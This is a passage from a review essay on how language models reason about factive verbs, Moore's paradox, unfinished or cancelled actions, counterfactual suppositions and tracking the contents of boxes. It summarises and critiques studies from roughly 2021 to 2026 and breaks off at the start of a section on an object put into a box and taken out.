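If the models did not understand the verbs, telling them not to check facts should have made little difference. Reminding them that the question is about "the user's stated belief" probably does not explain the improvement by itself. All three instructions contain that phrase, but accuracy rose much less when fact-checking was optional, and it fell when fact-checking was compulsory.

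The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Another model sorted 9,000 answers by their main line of reasoning, which in about 43% of them was checking the facts. On false statements, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. It had little or no effect in the other nine models, so attention to the claim cannot be the whole mechanism.

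Fact-checking does not explain everything either. Even when the instructions forbade fact-checking, the models scored 80.7% on false statements with the four ordinary belief expressions and 94.5% on true ones. Some of the errors on "vaguely remember" may not be real errors. "Remember that" is normally factive, so arguably nobody can remember, even vaguely, that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule, because it wasn't. A model's "no" may reflect a stricter reading of the verb than the one used for scoring.

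Models differ widely, and newer ones are not always better. On false beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 93%, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from 2026, scored 33%. An instruction not to fact-check raised the Qwen model's score to 96%, so it could do the task. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. They warn that an instruction like theirs could stop a model from correcting people who need correcting. Outside a multiple-choice test, an assistant can confirm that the user holds the belief and add that the belief is false.

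### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

Factuality rests on the idea that asserting something commits the speaker to it. In the 1940s, the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The first half commits the speaker to a belief that the second half denies.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested sentences like this on 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The models were told that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and had to decide whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin had to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and said, "The side gate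 is closed, but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing it, and the models' acceptance rate rose by an average of 53 points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. For ordinary sentences it rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the models were not just becoming more lenient.

The models therefore distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it, but they don't seem to do so by working out what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they would say if the evidence showed that the gate was closed but they believed that it was open. The models chose only "The gate is not closed." Yet when they had to guess who might utter Moore's sentence, they included a person in that position. Their written reasoning often relied on a remembered rule, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. The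 rule works for Robin's worksheet, but it is less clear that it would help with a news report, where a writer can pass on a claim without endorsing it or adding "but I don't believe that".

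## Intentions, unfinished actions and cancelled plans

A factuality label gives an event a single value, such as "certainly happened". But many events take time, and a text may describe any stage of them. For example, it may say only that a council wants a footbridge beside its road bridge.

| Stage | Report | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The council intended to build a footbridge. | The council had this aim at the time. | It set a date, or any work began. |
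| Scheduled | It scheduled the work for May. | There was a plan with a date. | Work began in May. |
| Begun | Builders began the footbridge. | Some work took place. | There was ever a footbridge. |
| Interrupted | A flood stopped the work in June. | Work had begun, and was unfinished in June. | It stayed unfinished. |
| Completed | The builders finished the footbridge in August. | In August there was a footbridge. | There still is one. |
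| Cancelled | The council cancelled the footbridge. | There had been a plan, and it lapsed. | The builders had done no work. |
| Reversed | The council took the footbridge down. | There had been a footbridge, and then there was none. | The council never built one. |

An event can skip some of these stages or go through them in another order. The council can cancel the footbridge before work begins or when it is half finished, and the builders can come back after the flood. Interruption and cancellation are also independent of each other. The flood stops the work, but the council still intends to build the footbridge, so it may yet be finished. If the council cancels the project, a crew that has not heard the news may carry on building.

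### Updating an intention

An intention should shrink as people carry out its steps. Asher and Lascarides, in *Intentions and Information in Discourse* (1994), give a rule for this, which they credit to earlier work by Asher and Robert Koons:

I(R[a₁; …; aₙ]), D(a₁; …; aⱼ) ⊨ I(R[aⱼ₊₁; …; aₙ]) ∧ ¬I(R[a₁; …; aⱼ])

Here a₁ to aₙ are the steps of a plan, I means that somebody intends what follows, R means "about to do or doing", and D means "having done". If somebody intends all *n* steps and has done the first *j*, they intend only the remaining steps. A council that plans to build a footbridge with foundations, a deck and railings intends to build only the deck and railings once it has laid the foundations.

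R covers both "about to do" and "doing", so this notation does not distinguish a footbridge due to be started tomorrow from one already under construction. The rule also removes steps from a plan only if somebody has done them. Asher and Lascarides discuss a speaker who suggests going home by five to reach the hardware store before it closes and finish some bookshelves that night. The listener works out that the trip is to buy a saw, and replies that there is no need, having borrowed one. The trip drops out of the plan although nobody has made it, because it no longer serves a purpose. Asher and Lascarides leave such cases open because, in their view, it was not yet clear how people revise intentions.

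The rule doesn't cover cancellation either, for the same reason. If the council cancels the footbridge after laying the foundations, it no longer intends to build the deck and railings, and neither has been built. The foundations still exist, so "cancelled" cannot simply mean that nothing happened.

### The man who turned back

Readers sometimes have to infer that a plan has ended. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023) use *DOLCE*, a formal system of categories for objects and events, to analyse an example in which a man walking to the station turns around before he gets there and goes home. They divide his trip into a walk, a turn and a second walk. The first walk executes a plan to reach the station, and the turn and second walk execute a plan to reach home. An event can execute a plan without completing it, as long as it does what the plan requires up to that point. The plan to reach the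 station exists only during the first walk, so it ends when he starts to turn.

This lets us say that the man was walking to the station, that he walked, and that he did not walk to the station. It is less clear that his first plan ended when he turned. He may have given it up a minute earlier and looked for a place to cross, or he may be going home to fetch his ticket and still intend to reach the station. Borgo and colleagues settle this by stipulation, which is reasonable in a worked example, but a reader who has only that sentence should probably leave it open.

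### The imperfective paradox

"The boy was running" implies that he ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that he built one. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*.

Some descriptions of actions include an endpoint and others do not. "Run" has no endpoint, so someone who is running has already run. Linguists call such descriptions *atelic*. "Build a gazebo" is *telic* because it has an endpoint, the finished gazebo, and someone who stops halfway has not built one. Whether a description is telic depends on the whole phrase and not only the verb, so "walk" is atelic but "walk to the station" is telic.

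The paradox is that "was building a gazebo" can be true even if the gazebo never exists. The linguist David Dowty explained this in 1977 with possible worlds. According to *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026), his account makes the sentence true if the carpenter finishes in all "inertia worlds", where events take their course without interruption. The actual world need not be one of them. The man who turned back is a difficult case for this account because nothing external stopped him. Either his change of mind counts as an interruption, or it was never true that he was walking to the station.

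### Do models assume that people finish what they start?

Ma and Miyao tested whether models correctly distinguish verbs like "run" from verbs like "build". Their dataset has 400 items, 100 in each of four conditions. For each item, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a text. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In the basic prompt, they told the model to act as a strict logician and not to use common-sense assumptions.

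| Text | Statement | Correct answer | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athletes were running. | The athletes ran. | True | 97–100% |
| The athletes were running when a hailstorm interrupted them. | The athletes ran. | True | 85–98% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown | 0–47% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False | 3–47% |

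When the text did not mention an interruption, six of the seven models answered "true" to at least 94% of statements like "The carpenter built a gazebo", while Qwen2.5 did so for 53%. Ma and Miyao call this tendency to assume that an action was completed *teleological bias*. A model that always inferred "did" from "was doing" would also score highly on running, so the high scores there are not evidence of understanding.

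Failing the interrupted gazebo example is more serious, though the accuracy figures exaggerate the problem. A carpenter whose frame blows down can start again, so someone reasoning strictly might well answer "unknown", which counts as wrong. Gemma 2 scored only 3%, but it answered "true" just half the time, and nearly all its other answers were neither "true" nor "false". The share of "true" answers, which ranged from 46% to 75%, is a better measure of the bias.

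Three other prompts reduced the bias. One stated the linguistic rule about building and running. Another asked the model to reason step by step about whether the action had an endpoint and reached it. The third made the model first list three situations where the action happens but the result does not. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Prompt | "Built" correctly left open | "Ran" correctly accepted | "Built" accepted despite an interruption |
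|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9% | 99% | 54% |
| States the rule | 35% | 94% | 40% |
| Step by step | 67% | 60% | 26% |
| Lists three failures | 80% | 22% | 17% |

Only the prompt that stated the rule improved results without making them much worse elsewhere, and it had little effect on some models. The other two mostly made models reject valid inferences along with invalid ones. The last prompt nearly forces this error because it asks for three situations in which athletes were running but did not run, and no such situation exists.

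Larger models did better when Ma and Miyao tried five sizes of Qwen2.5 with the basic prompt. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, treated every unfinished project as complete, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly left open whether 91% of them were completed. The 72-billion-parameter model was about as good as the 32-billion one at telling the two kinds of action apart. The bias in the main experiment may therefore be more typical of small models from 2023 and 2024 than of language models in general.

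### What the representations show

Ma and Miyao also argue that the models encode the difference between "was building" and "built" but that strong expectations of success override this difference. Their evidence comes from BERT, an older model that was not among the seven. They measured how similar BERT's vectors were for the two forms of each verb, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The median was about 0.75 for verbs of creation, such as "build", and 0.78 for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross". If the seven models erred because they could not tell the two forms apart, one would expect more errors on motion verbs, whose forms were more similar, but the models made more errors on creation verbs.

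This is weak support for the claim. The comparison covers only four classes of verb, one of which has just eight members, and the difference between 0.75 and 0.78 is small. Almost any model will also give "was building" and "built" different vectors because the words are different. This difference does not show that the vectors carry information about whether anyone finished building, let alone that the seven models had this information and did not use it. A better test would look for this information in the activations of the models that made the errors, then use activation patching to see whether it affects their answers.

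### Happening and going to plan

An activity with no endpoint of its own, such as sleeping, can still have a planned one. *CoRE* (2025), a study of how models reason about the outcomes of events, gives the example of Sam, who wants to sleep at night. The outcome depends on whether Sam achieved that goal, regardless of whether the text says that Sam "slept well" or "was sleeping well".

Jhang's *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (2026), a follow-up to Ma and Miyao, separated these two things. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. The first experiment repeated the four conditions with 80 items each and had the model give either a label or a probability, directly or after reasoning step by step.

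| Text and statement | Average probability: direct | Average probability: step by step | Correct labels: direct | Correct labels: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was building → built | 94% | 83% | 16% | 100% |
| Was building, interrupted → built | 64% | 50% | 11% | 24% |
| Was running → ran | 98% | 88% | 100% | 9% |
| Was running, interrupted → ran | 99% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

In the model's labels, reasoning replaced one error with the opposite one, and the model now answered "unknown" for 73 of the 80 uninterrupted activities. Its probabilities changed much less, and it still assigned a fairly high probability to the carpenter having finished. The measured effect of reasoning evidently depends heavily on the form of the answer, so a test that uses only labels can be misleading.

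Another English experiment kept the activities but changed the statements. One version said only that the activity took place, and the other said that people completed as much of it as they had planned.

| Statement | Interrupted? | Average probability: direct | Average probability: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity took place | No | 97% | 94% |
| The activity took place | Yes | 97% | 96% |
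| They completed it as planned | No | 36% | 43% |
| They completed it as planned | Yes | 15% | 16% |

A sensible reader would say roughly the same. Four other models, tested on fewer items, also gave the activity a much higher probability of having taken place than of having gone as planned. The gap was 39 to 56 points without an interruption and 75 to 85 points with one.

On the same items, after reasoning step by step, Qwen3-8B labelled the activity as having taken place in only 2 of 80 cases when nothing interrupted it, but in 31 when something did. This is odd, because an interruption cannot make it any truer that somebody ran. Jhang suggests that mentioning an interruption draws attention to the fact that the activity was already under way, and that without one the model looks for an endpoint that the text never mentions. The effect does not appear in every model. Gemma 31B, one of the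 four other models, labelled every uninterrupted activity as having taken place, so an interruption could not raise the rate.

An experiment in Mandarin suggests why models do badly when the building of a gazebo is interrupted. Mandarin can mark that an action took place separately from whether it reached its result, while English "built" conveys both. When the Mandarin statement marked the result, Qwen3-8B gave it an average probability of 77% without an interruption and 3% with one. In English, the figures were 94% and 64%. The Mandarin and English items differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the model clearly can take an interruption into account. Some of its English errors may come from treating "built a gazebo" as "did some building".

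As a broader explanation, Jhang hypothesizes that a model reasoning step by step commits too early to one reading of the statement. The experiments measured only outputs.

### Human readers assume completion too

Ma and Miyao took their correct answers from linguistic theory. Three native speakers checked whether the sentences were grammatical, natural and clear, but nobody checked whether ordinary readers would give the same answers. If readers also assume that the carpenter finished, it seems unfair to call the models biased.

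This objection is largely right for texts that mention no interruption, because people often infer that an action in progress was completed. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers questions such as whether "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means that "I ate a strawberry" is also true. They tested 30 telic phrases, which describe actions with a natural endpoint and for which theory predicts the answer "no". Only 4 drew mostly "no" answers, while 14 drew mostly "yes" and 12 divided the participants. One of the four was "write a novel", which people are more likely to leave unfinished than eating a strawberry, and one participant reported considering how likely the person was to finish.

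So a model that answers "yes" about the strawberry is behaving like many people, even though the question includes the word "necessarily". Ma and Miyao's models answered more uniformly than people did, with most of them inferring completion almost every time. Unlike the human participants, the models had been instructed to ignore common sense.

The objection is weaker when the text mentions an interruption. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, repeated the survey with additions such as a camping stove that runs out of fuel while the speaker is boiling an egg. Answers shifted towards "no" for nearly all the phrases describing a momentary event, such as "catch the ball", and for almost half of those describing a longer process. Some of the others could shift only slightly because most people had already answered "no", as they did for the novel.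 But people still disagreed about whether somebody who gave up before the last chapter "read a book" and whether a walker with a sprained ankle "walked up a mountain". Phrases like these may have no single right answer against which to judge a model.

Pruś and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same phrases, and its answers were much less divided. With an interruption, it answered "yes" less than 5% of the time for 27 of the 28 telic phrases. The exception was "read a book", for which the interruption raised its "yes" answers from 0% to 85%. Without an interruption, its answers varied between phrases, but not always in ways that make sense. It answered "yes" 79% of the time when asked whether the speaker had boiled a lobster, but only 25% of the time for an egg. It inferred "I studied history" from "I was studying history" 25% of the time, but nearly always when something had interrupted the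 studying. Jhang later found the same odd effect in Qwen3-8B.

### Plans withdrawn before anyone acts

Ma and Miyao describe the storm that destroys the gazebo's frame as a "cancellation", but the storm only stops the work. The carpenter may still want a gazebo and start again the next day. Jhang also used actions that had already begun, as did Pruś and colleagues. None of these experiments tests the simplest kind of cancelled plan, in which the council schedules a closure for May and withdraws it in April.

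Results for interrupted actions may not carry over to cancelled plans. A carpenter who gives up on a gazebo before buying any wood was never building one, while a carpenter who gives up halfway through was building one but didn't finish. A model that answers "no" to "Did he build a gazebo?" is right in both cases without having to distinguish them. Testing whether it can distinguish them would require separate questions about whether there was a plan, whether work began, whether anyone finished it and whether anyone still intends to.

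## Reasoning from a supposition and returning to the facts

After the council cancels the bridge closure, people can still discuss what would have happened: "If the bridge had closed, buses would have used Dock Road." To understand this sentence, a reader has to be able to reason within the supposition, where the bridge is closed and the buses need another route. The reader also has to be able to return to the facts, where the bridge probably stayed open, and recognize that the sentence isn't enough to tell whether any bus used Dock Road.

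A model can reason from a supposition without being able to return to the facts. If it only associates a closed bridge with Dock Road, it will output "Dock Road" when asked which way the buses would have gone, which is correct, but also when asked which way they actually went, which is wrong.

The form of a conditional also affects which facts a reader can carry into the supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. The reader keeps the fact that Kennedy was killed when judging the first sentence, but not the second. Or suppose we know that buses crossed the river on 1 May and that the bridge and Dock Road are the only ways across.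 Then "If the bridge closed, buses used Dock Road" must be true. "If the bridge had closed, buses would have used Dock Road" could still be false, because the bus company might have cancelled the service.

### Vegetarian cats and vegetarian pets

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested both abilities by comparing the probabilities that five early language models assigned to two possible endings of a text. The table shows how often the models assigned the higher probability to the right ending in large sets of generated examples.

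| Text | Right ending | GPT-3 | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| If cats were vegetarians… Families would feed cats with | cabbages | 71% | 34–67% |
| If cats were vegetarians… In reality, families feed cats with | fish | 72% | 42–61% |
| If the pets were vegetarians… In fact, people feed the pets with | fish | 48% | 36–53% |
| Because the pets are vegetarians… In fact, people feed the pets with | cabbages | 68% | 47–69% |

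The first two rows differ in whether the text stays inside the supposition. Only GPT-3 clearly changed its preference between them. RoBERTa, for example, preferred cabbages 61% of the time inside the supposition and 57% after "in reality", so it was probably reacting to the word "vegetarians" in both cases.

The third row is the more important test because the model can't rely on general knowledge about what these particular pets eat. It has to infer that they aren't vegetarians from the wording "if the pets were". GPT-3 preferred fish more often here than after "Because the pets are vegetarians" (48% against 32%), so the grammar had some effect. But with no first sentence, it preferred fish 74% of the time, so the supposition made fish less likely when, if anything, it should have made fish more likely.

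GPT-3 did better on a small set of handwritten texts, preferring the right ending 62.5% of the time after a counterfactual. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest that these texts contained words associated with both endings, and that these associations may have cancelled out, giving the grammar more influence.

### Questions that a supposition does not answer

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, put questions directly to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They used invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. When the text stated that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, the models nearly always answered "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" correctly. The researchers then changed the text in several ways, including:

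- The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights.
- If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, they might have contributed to equality.
- In a progressive society, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights.

The question stayed the same, but the right answer was now "None", because none of these texts says what the Zogloxians fought for. Every model did much worse, especially with modal verbs such as "might", though most did fairly well with a simple "did not". In about 95% of its errors across all the altered texts, GPT-3.5 answered as if the text were a plain statement.

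The answer format probably exaggerates the problem with "might". The answer had to be either a phrase from the text or "None", when a helpful reader would prefer to say "possibly women's rights". The format doesn't explain the problem with "would have fought", which naturally implies that the Zogloxians did not fight.

The invented names cannot explain the drop, because the Zogloxians were just as unfamiliar in the plain statements, which the models understood almost perfectly. Invented names can still make a text harder on their own. *MemoReason* (2026) fills the same document templates with either real or fictitious facts, and reports lower performance on the fictitious versions.

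Basmov and colleagues also tested models on texts about real people and things. When the supposed claim agreed with a model's existing knowledge, the model was more likely to give it as the answer, even though the text didn't assert it. When the claim conflicted with that knowledge, most models gave the correct answer, "None", more often. This raised their scores, but they were responding to the conflict rather than to the "if" or "might". GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts), LLaMA 2 and Mixtral had seemed unaffected by such conflicts when the text made plain statements, so tests that use only plain statements can miss the problem.

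Most models did better with a second prompt that asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer, but suppositions remained harder than plain statements and denials.

### When the premise conflicts with stored knowledge

A supposition about Paris poses a problem that one about the Zogloxians doesn't. The model has *parametric knowledge* of Paris, which means facts that it learned in training and stores in its weights. It has to set one of these facts aside while still using others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, describe two ways to fail, which these questions illustrate:

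| Question | First step | Second step | Right answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | The tower is in Paris (stored). | Paris is in Italy (supposed). | Italy | "France" ignores the premise. |
| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | The tower is in Paris (stored). | Paris is in France (stored). | France | "Canada" over-applies the premise. |

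Even the answer "Italy" depends on which facts we keep, because if Paris were Italian, the Eiffel Tower might never have been built. The question has a clear answer only because most people would imagine moving the city and keeping everything in it the same.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt told the model to assume one causal link.

- *The link is already known.* Heavy rain causes flooding. Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? Accuracy was 90–100%.
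- *The link is new.* Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? Accuracy was 60–75%.
- *The link contradicts stored knowledge.* Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does heavy rain help cacti grow? Accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing.
- *The link is irrelevant.* Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? Accuracy was high, and GPT-5's was nearly perfect.

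These models therefore had more trouble accepting a false premise than ignoring an irrelevant one. The 50% figure may understate their ability, because a language model generated the chains of events and some of the questions have no clear answer. For example, someone who fully accepts that heavy rain makes deserts expand can still doubt that it helps cacti.

The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, and these had the opposite problem. During later training on suppositions, they quickly learned to repeat whatever name the supposition contained. This shortcut correctly gives "Italy" for the Paris question but wrongly gives "Canada" for the New York question. The models never learned to handle irrelevant suppositions well, although these made up a third of the examples. When the researchers included suppositions in the training from the start,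 accuracy approached 100% on every type of question, so transformers can learn to apply a premise selectively. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models lean towards stored facts because their developers train them to be factual, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

GPT-2 small also tends to copy false claims from its prompt. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), only 5% of the model's completions were factual when the prompt began with "Redefine". Changing the strength of two attention heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that work in parallel, raised this to 46%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) tested such heads with the true word in the prompt instead, and they suppressed the true word. These heads therefore seem to limit copying, whether or not the copied word is true.

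A model can reasonably reject a document's claim that Paris is in Italy, but somebody who says "suppose Paris were in Italy" hasn't claimed anything. How models respond to false documents depends on how convincing the documents are. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in the text. In the other, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. Large models can evidently rely too much on a prompt as well as too little.

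### Pearl's three steps

Answering the Eiffel Tower question requires only its stated premise and general knowledge. Other counterfactuals are about a particular occasion, and answering them requires inferring an unrecorded fact about it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides this reasoning into three steps.

Suppose a bus journey takes *y* = 2*x* + *u* minutes, where *x* is the distance in kilometres and *u* is that day's delay from traffic. On 1 May, a bus took the 5-kilometre route over the bridge and arrived after 16 minutes. How long would it have taken on the 8-kilometre route by Dock Road with the same delay?

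1. *Infer the background conditions* (Pearl calls this abduction). The delay was *u* = 16 − 2 × 5 = 6 minutes.
2. *Intervene.* Change the distance to 8 kilometres and keep the delay at 6 minutes.
3. *Predict.* The journey would have taken 2 × 8 + 6 = 22 minutes.

If the delay is usually 3 minutes, someone who skips the first step will answer 19 minutes. That is a good forecast for an ordinary day, but the question is about 1 May, when traffic was bad. The actual journey still took 16 minutes, whatever we suppose about Dock Road.

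Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in another paper called *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems like this one. Each problem lists several pairs of *x* and *y*, points to one pair and gives a new *x*. The number that multiplies *x* (2 in the bus example) varies between problems, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. With enough pairs, a model with GPT-2's architecture came close to the smallest possible error. A version without attention did not improve with more pairs, which makes sense because the model has to retrieve the right pair. Spreading the same number of attention heads over more layers helped, as did more varied training data.

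A transformer can therefore learn this calculation when it trains on nothing else. It is less clear that the model works out the delay. As Miller and colleagues point out, there is a formula that uses only observed values. For the bus, it starts from the actual time and adds 2 minutes for each extra kilometre:

16 + 2 × (8 − 5) = 22

The delay never appears in it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model represents the delay as a separate quantity.

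Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, made the first step harder to avoid by using short computer programs with a hidden number. One of their programs takes an input *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8, and follows these rules:

- If *x* is above 15 and *r* is below 5, return *x* + *r*.
- If *x* is above 15 and *r* is 5 or more, return *r* × *x*.
- Otherwise, return *r* − *x*.

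Suppose the program returned 23 when *x* was 20. Multiplying would have given at least 100, so the program must have added, and *r* was 3. If *x* had been 10, it would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. A second version of the question gives the value of *r*, so the model only has to make the intervention, setting *x* to 10, and predict the result. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much having to infer *r* lowers accuracy.

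For strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy was 25–40% lower when they had to infer the hidden number. In a harder set, with three hidden numbers per program, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of possible answers only 42% of the time. In their written reasoning, some models assumed a value, such as *r* = 3, because the problem looked too complex. That amounts to skipping Pearl's first step, as the person who answers 19 minutes does.

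Training can reduce the gap. Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen models on programs with simple "if" rules, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The models also improved on programs with loops and on word problems. Training them to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning helped mainly on programs similar to those in the training set. Newer models may well have closed some of the gap, since reinforcement learning on code and mathematics is now common.

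### Undoing a supposition

A model that can follow a change to a problem should also be able to reverse the change and return to its original answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, writes and answers a version with something changed, and then undoes the change and answers again. For the bus, with a known delay of 6 minutes, the distances would be 5, 8 and 5 kilometres, and the answers should be 16, 22 and 16 minutes. The model passes if its first and third answers match. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a model can pass even if its first answer is wrong.

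Lin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models. On school mathematics problems, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent. On questions about short Python programs, the reverse was generally true. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised solutions to the mathematics problems. A simpler explanation is that the consistency test is harder, because the model has to write two further questions and answer them. In several of the failures the researchers examined, the third question did not restore the original one. One model repeated the change it was supposed to undo.

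A model can also pass the test without any counterfactual reasoning. If it ignored both changes and answered "16 minutes" three times, its answers would be consistent. It can also copy the first answer into the third, since all three normally appear in one continuous text. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this copying when they rewarded a model for consistency and trained it for too long. They suggest generating the three steps separately and passing only the previous answer to the next step.

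Consistency was still useful for filtering answers. When models had to retry until their first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average, most became more accurate on mathematics problems with an added condition. But the prompt in this test includes an instruction to undo the change. Someone who reads "If the bridge had closed" gets no such instruction and has to infer from the wording that the bridge did not close.

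### Frontier models in 2026

The results on returning to the facts come from models that are now old. The pets experiment used GPT-3, and the Zogloxians experiment used GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, but on reasoning within a supposition rather than on returning to the facts.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked language models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Because these questions have no single right answer, GPT-5.4 graded each response on whether its text supported its causal links, and on criteria such as keeping to the premise and covering the important mechanisms. Out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 64.6, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and four other models scored 52 to 56.

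Among responses that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 strayed from the premise in 14.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 30.3% and the others in 35.5% to 38.8%. Every model more often left gaps in explaining how one event would lead to another, with rates of 49% to 70%. The scores are not percentages of correct answers, and the grader comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. The grader agreed with human graders fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans themselves.

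Results from formal tests are harder to interpret. CLADDER, a popular program for generating causal questions, provides a causal structure and some probabilities with each yes-or-no question. Recent reasoning models often score above 90%, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Removing the background conditions and the causal structure, which a formal solution needs, lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by at most 4.2 points. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the questions scored 87%.

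On CounterBench, a similar set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions with abstract names, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. Vashishtha and colleagues had already criticised CounterBench as too easy in one respect, because nothing is hidden and a model only has to change the inputs and work forwards. The low scores may therefore be partly due to problems with the questions, the official answers or the prompts, and they don't establish that the models cannot reason counterfactually. The classifier, which was trained on CLADDER's questions, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so these questions contain usable surface patterns too.

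## Following a changing world and what its characters believe

The facts a text describes can change as it goes on. Suppose a report says that the council closed a bridge on Monday, reopened it on Tuesday and closed it again on Thursday. To know whether buses could cross on Wednesday, a reader has to work out the *world state*, meaning what is true at a given moment in the situation the text describes.

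A language model could do this by updating a summary after each sentence, so that the current state of the bridge is already available when somebody asks. Or it could leave the three events where they are and gather them only when asked. A mistake in a running summary would affect every later answer, while a model that gathers events late might find all three but get their order wrong.

Early studies showed that models follow such changes to some extent. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used linear probes to read objects' changing states from language models' activations, and also altered these represented states. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a test with objects in numbered boxes, and models showed some ability to follow several changes. These results are consistent with both methods, because being able to read a state from the activations doesn't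 show when or how the model computed it.

### What the activations contain when the question arrives

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the box test to find out. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives up to twelve instructions to put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and most of their detailed results come from CodeLlama.

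They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the":

- *Global* probes predict which box each object is in, if any.
- *Local* probes predict whether each object is in the box that the question is about.
- *Mention* probes predict whether the text mentions each object at all.

If CodeLlama kept a summary of all seven boxes, the global probes should have worked. But for objects that the text mentioned, they were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy overstates how well they worked, since only 57% of the objects they placed in the queried box were really there. Still, they did clearly better than the global probes, and the mention probes also did well, so the activations contained the list of objects but not which boxes they were in.

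The model might have kept a summary earlier and dropped it once the question made most of it irrelevant. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each instruction, where the model has just read about a change to that box. The probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of their predictions were correct.

CodeLlama seems to gather the relevant events in parallel. The box's earlier and final contents were most readable in roughly the same layers, and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. If the model replayed the changes one after another in successive layers after reading the question, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers.

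This is good evidence against a running summary, but only under conditions in which the models did badly. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama gave the exact contents of a box only 29% of the time after a single change to it, partly because "Box 1 contains the" leaves no natural way to say that the box is empty. Two worked examples raised its accuracy to 91%, but the probes used the prompts without examples. Tang and colleagues also found signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama does the task, so a model that performs well may do the task differently.

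### Putting an object in and taking it out

Consider a short text in which a watch goes into a box and comes out again:

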